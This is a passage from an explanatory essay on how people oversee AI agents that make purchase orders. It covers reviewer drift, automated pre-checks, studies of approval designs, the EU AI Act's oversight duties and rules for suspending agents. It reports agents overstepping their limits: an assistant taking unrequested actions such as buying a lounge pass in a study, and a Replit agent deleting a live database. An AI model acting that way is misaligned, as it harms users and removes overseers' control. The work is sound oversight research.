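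Mitchell and colleagues recommend a similar approach for agents, in which people regularly spend periods doing the underlying task unaided and rotate between assisted and unassisted work. If working out an order by hand takes ten minutes and reviewing one takes a minute, doing five of every 100 orders by hand would add 45 minutes. Mitchell and colleagues present no test of whether this practice restores a reviewer's catch rate.

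Time away from the agent may be enough to reverse drift in a buyer who has only been deferring to it. In a study by Vicente and Matute, students who weren't told the AI's error rate made more mistakes as the assisted phase went on, then markedly fewer once the AI was gone. That amounts to a small drift and its reversal within one session. In one of their earlier experiments, however, errors hardly fell after the AI's help ended.

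If the buyer's idea of a normal stock level has shifted, practising without the agent could even entrench the error. A buyer who now regards 17 weeks' stock as normal will order that much by hand. Somebody therefore has to compare the buyer's figures with sales records or with the judgement of a person who has never used the agent.

Rotating buyers between teams can bring in such a person, but it won't help if the newcomer learns the job by studying last month's orders, or if every team uses the same agent. Each rotation also loses some local knowledge, since a buyer who has just arrived from office supplies may not know which garden chairs sell in a wet summer.

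### Changing the decision

A company could use an automated check to pass routine orders and send only the rest to a buyer, who would then read fewer than 100 a week. The buyer could focus on the orders that need attention, but no one would see a flawed order that the check passed.

Let s be the share of flawed orders that still reach the buyers. The change increases the number of flaws that buyers catch only if

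s × new catch rate > old catch rate

Suppose the check passes 80 orders, including 2 flawed ones, and sends the buyers 20, including 8 flawed ones, so s is 0.8. For the company to be better off, buyers who were catching 10% of flawed orders must catch more than 12.5% of those they now see, while buyers who were catching 60% must catch more than 75%. The change is therefore much more likely to help a team that has stopped reading the orders than one that still reads them carefully.

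#### Do people look harder at fewer requests?

This calculation depends on whether people pay more attention when the queue gets shorter. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass.

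One group had to approve or deny every action. For a second group, a language model had already approved eight actions, all necessary for the task. A third group wrote a standing rule for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. Each rule could allow the action, forbid it or make the assistant ask each time.

| Design | Requests per person | Unrequested actions blocked | Unrequested actions approved when the assistant asked | Total time per person |
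|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% | 142 seconds |
| Model approves some first | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% | 120 seconds |
| Users write standing rules | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% | 129 seconds |

With the model's help, unrequested actions made up 70% of the requests people saw, up from 39%. People also spent about 12 seconds on each request instead of 8, although the remaining requests may have been harder. Yet they blocked slightly fewer of the unrequested actions. The shorter queue saved time, but there is no sign that it made people stricter.

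The standing rules protected people least. After adjustment, the group using them blocked unrequested actions 20 percentage points less often than the group that decided on each action individually. People chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions when the assistant asked. Participants felt about equally in control under all three designs, so a company could not choose between them based on how in control users felt.

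Yan later added people to the standing-rules group without random assignment, but the originally randomised participants showed a similar difference. A bigger weakness is that some of the seven actions may not have been flawed. Almost everyone approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, and a competent reviewer might well do the same. The participants were also new to the assistant, had no money at stake and finished in about 11 minutes. Someone worn down by months of requests might benefit more from getting fewer.

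#### The last human check

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, argue that people must remain involved because only users know what they really want, and because an attacker who can mislead an agent may also be able to mislead the model that checks it. Of the 21 agent products they examined in April 2026, 15 asked people to approve actions during the work. Wang and colleagues concede that constant approval requests turn users into "OK-button machines", and judge that no existing method gives strong protection for little effort.

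They take the popularity of human approval as evidence that automated judgement isn't ready. That argument has since become weaker, because Claude Code now uses an automated check by default. In Anthropic's test, described earlier, the check stopped 89% of the planted dangerous commands, while human testers caught 13.6%. If the two missed commands independently of each other, using both would stop

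1 − 0.11 × 0.864 = 90.5%

of them, so the human check would add only 1.5 percentage points. A reviewer who caught 60% would raise the total to 95.6%. Keeping a person in the process is therefore worth much more if that person is paying attention. The person might also recognise an order that makes no sense for the business, which an automated check may have no information about.

If the company already knows about a flaw, a simple rule may work better than either. Mitchell and colleagues recommend automated checks for properties that need no judgement. Software could stop every order that would leave more than eight weeks' stock, as reliably in week 20 as in week 1. This would not reverse the buyers' drift, but it would prevent the losses from that flaw. The company would still have to protect the limit, because people can loosen a limit in software just as they loosened the O-ring limits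 at NASA.

Permissions can expand in the same way. Wang and colleagues point out that each click on "always allow" widens what an agent can do, and that products lack a principled way to narrow it again. In July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database, which they attribute to settings that gave it access to far more than its task required. A company could make standing permissions expire after a month, so that someone must justify renewing them.

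#### Whole plans and batches

A buyer could also review a week's orders together. Mitchell and colleagues suggest letting the agent finish a unit of work and then showing the reviewer all the changes at once. If the software sorted the 100 orders by how many weeks' stock each would leave, the ten over-orders would appear next to one another. The buyer could then see a recurring fault in the agent's forecasts, which is harder to notice when each slightly large order comes up on a different day.

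Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than single actions, which may mean that people engage more with larger decisions. Grouping orders into batches might therefore help a buyer review them, but it also lets the buyer approve 100 orders with one click. The buyer has to see the batch before anything irreversible happens, so the agent should prepare the orders but not send them. No one has tested whether batches help people who have stopped reading single orders catch more errors.

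### Changing the organisation

These remedies won't last if the company punishes people for using them. A buyer who must clear 100 orders by noon will hurry through a forced pause, and one who knows that the manager accepts 17 weeks' stock has no reason to object to it. Barkett and colleagues recommend ways to counter the four mechanisms that keep an organisation accepting a flaw. They wrote their recommendations for AI developers, but several also suit companies that use agents.

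The first way to reverse drift is to separate safety decisions from responsibility for output. Barkett and colleagues want safety staff to be able to delay a release without being overruled by the managers responsible for the schedule. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers not benefit from approvals and that companies drop productivity targets that discourage scrutiny. In purchasing, the person who rechecks past orders could report to the finance director instead of the manager who chose the agent. This costs all or part of an extra salary, and some orders will take longer.

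Barkett and colleagues also propose that every safety objection should receive a written answer and go to someone outside the chain of command under pressure. A record would help a buyer who raises the same problem two years later. But formal procedures did not prevent the loss of Challenger, whose engineers argued their case for hours, and Robodebt continued despite written legal advice. Objections probably also need a deadline, after which orders of the disputed kind stop until someone with authority answers.

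A company should approve each new version of an agent only on evidence from that version. To be 95% confident that a version gets fewer than 5% of orders wrong, the company could require 59 sound recommendations in a row, because an agent with a 5% flaw rate would do that only 4.8% of the time. Even an agent with a 2% flaw rate would pass only 30% of the time. A company that finds this too strict can test more orders and allow a few flaws, but it should choose the numbers before it sees the results.

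#### Rules for suspending an agent

Barkett and colleagues recommend enforceable conditions for withdrawing an agent, and say each expansion of its use should depend on evidence that it is safe. Otherwise, the people who want it stopped have to prove that it is dangerous, as the Thiokol engineers had to before the Challenger launch.

Suppose an independent reviewer rechecks a random 100 of the agent's orders each month, and the company suspends automatic purchasing if the staff approved eight or more flawed ones. In week 1, the staff let through 4 flawed orders in every 100. At that rate, the company would suspend purchasing by mistake in about 5% of months. In week 20, they let through 9 in every 100, which would give a 69% chance of suspension in any one month and a 90% chance within two months. Because the rule counts flawed orders that people have approved, it responds to drift in the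 staff's approvals even if the agent has not changed.

A rule like this works only if managers cannot quietly waive it. NASA's managers waived the launch constraint on the O-rings for one flight after another. The company should therefore name in advance who may lift a suspension, exclude anyone with a purchasing target, and require new evidence that the problem is gone. Suspensions are expensive because buyers have to do the work by hand, but this also gives them some of the unaided practice they have been missing.

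No controlled study shows that any of these measures reverses drift. Barkett and colleagues warn that new rules are unlikely to be enough, because organisations come to accept flaws while following their rules.

#### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act addresses automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, as part of its rules on human oversight of high-risk AI systems. These include many of the systems used in areas such as recruitment and credit. Developers must supply them in a form that lets the people overseeing them remain aware of this tendency, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system.

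These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. That law entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Under the EU AI Act's *Article 113*, the duties now start on 2 December 2027 for systems classed as high-risk because of their use. For high-risk systems built into products, they start on 2 August 2028, according to the trade association Leaseurope. An agent that orders garden chairs would probably fall into neither group.

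Awareness is a weak requirement, since coding-agent users who knew about the risks were no more careful than the rest. Vicente and Matute also object that current legislation does not define adequate supervision or the skills it requires. Article 14 sets no minimum share of flawed recommendations that a team must catch, so a team could be fully aware of automation bias and still miss nine out of ten.
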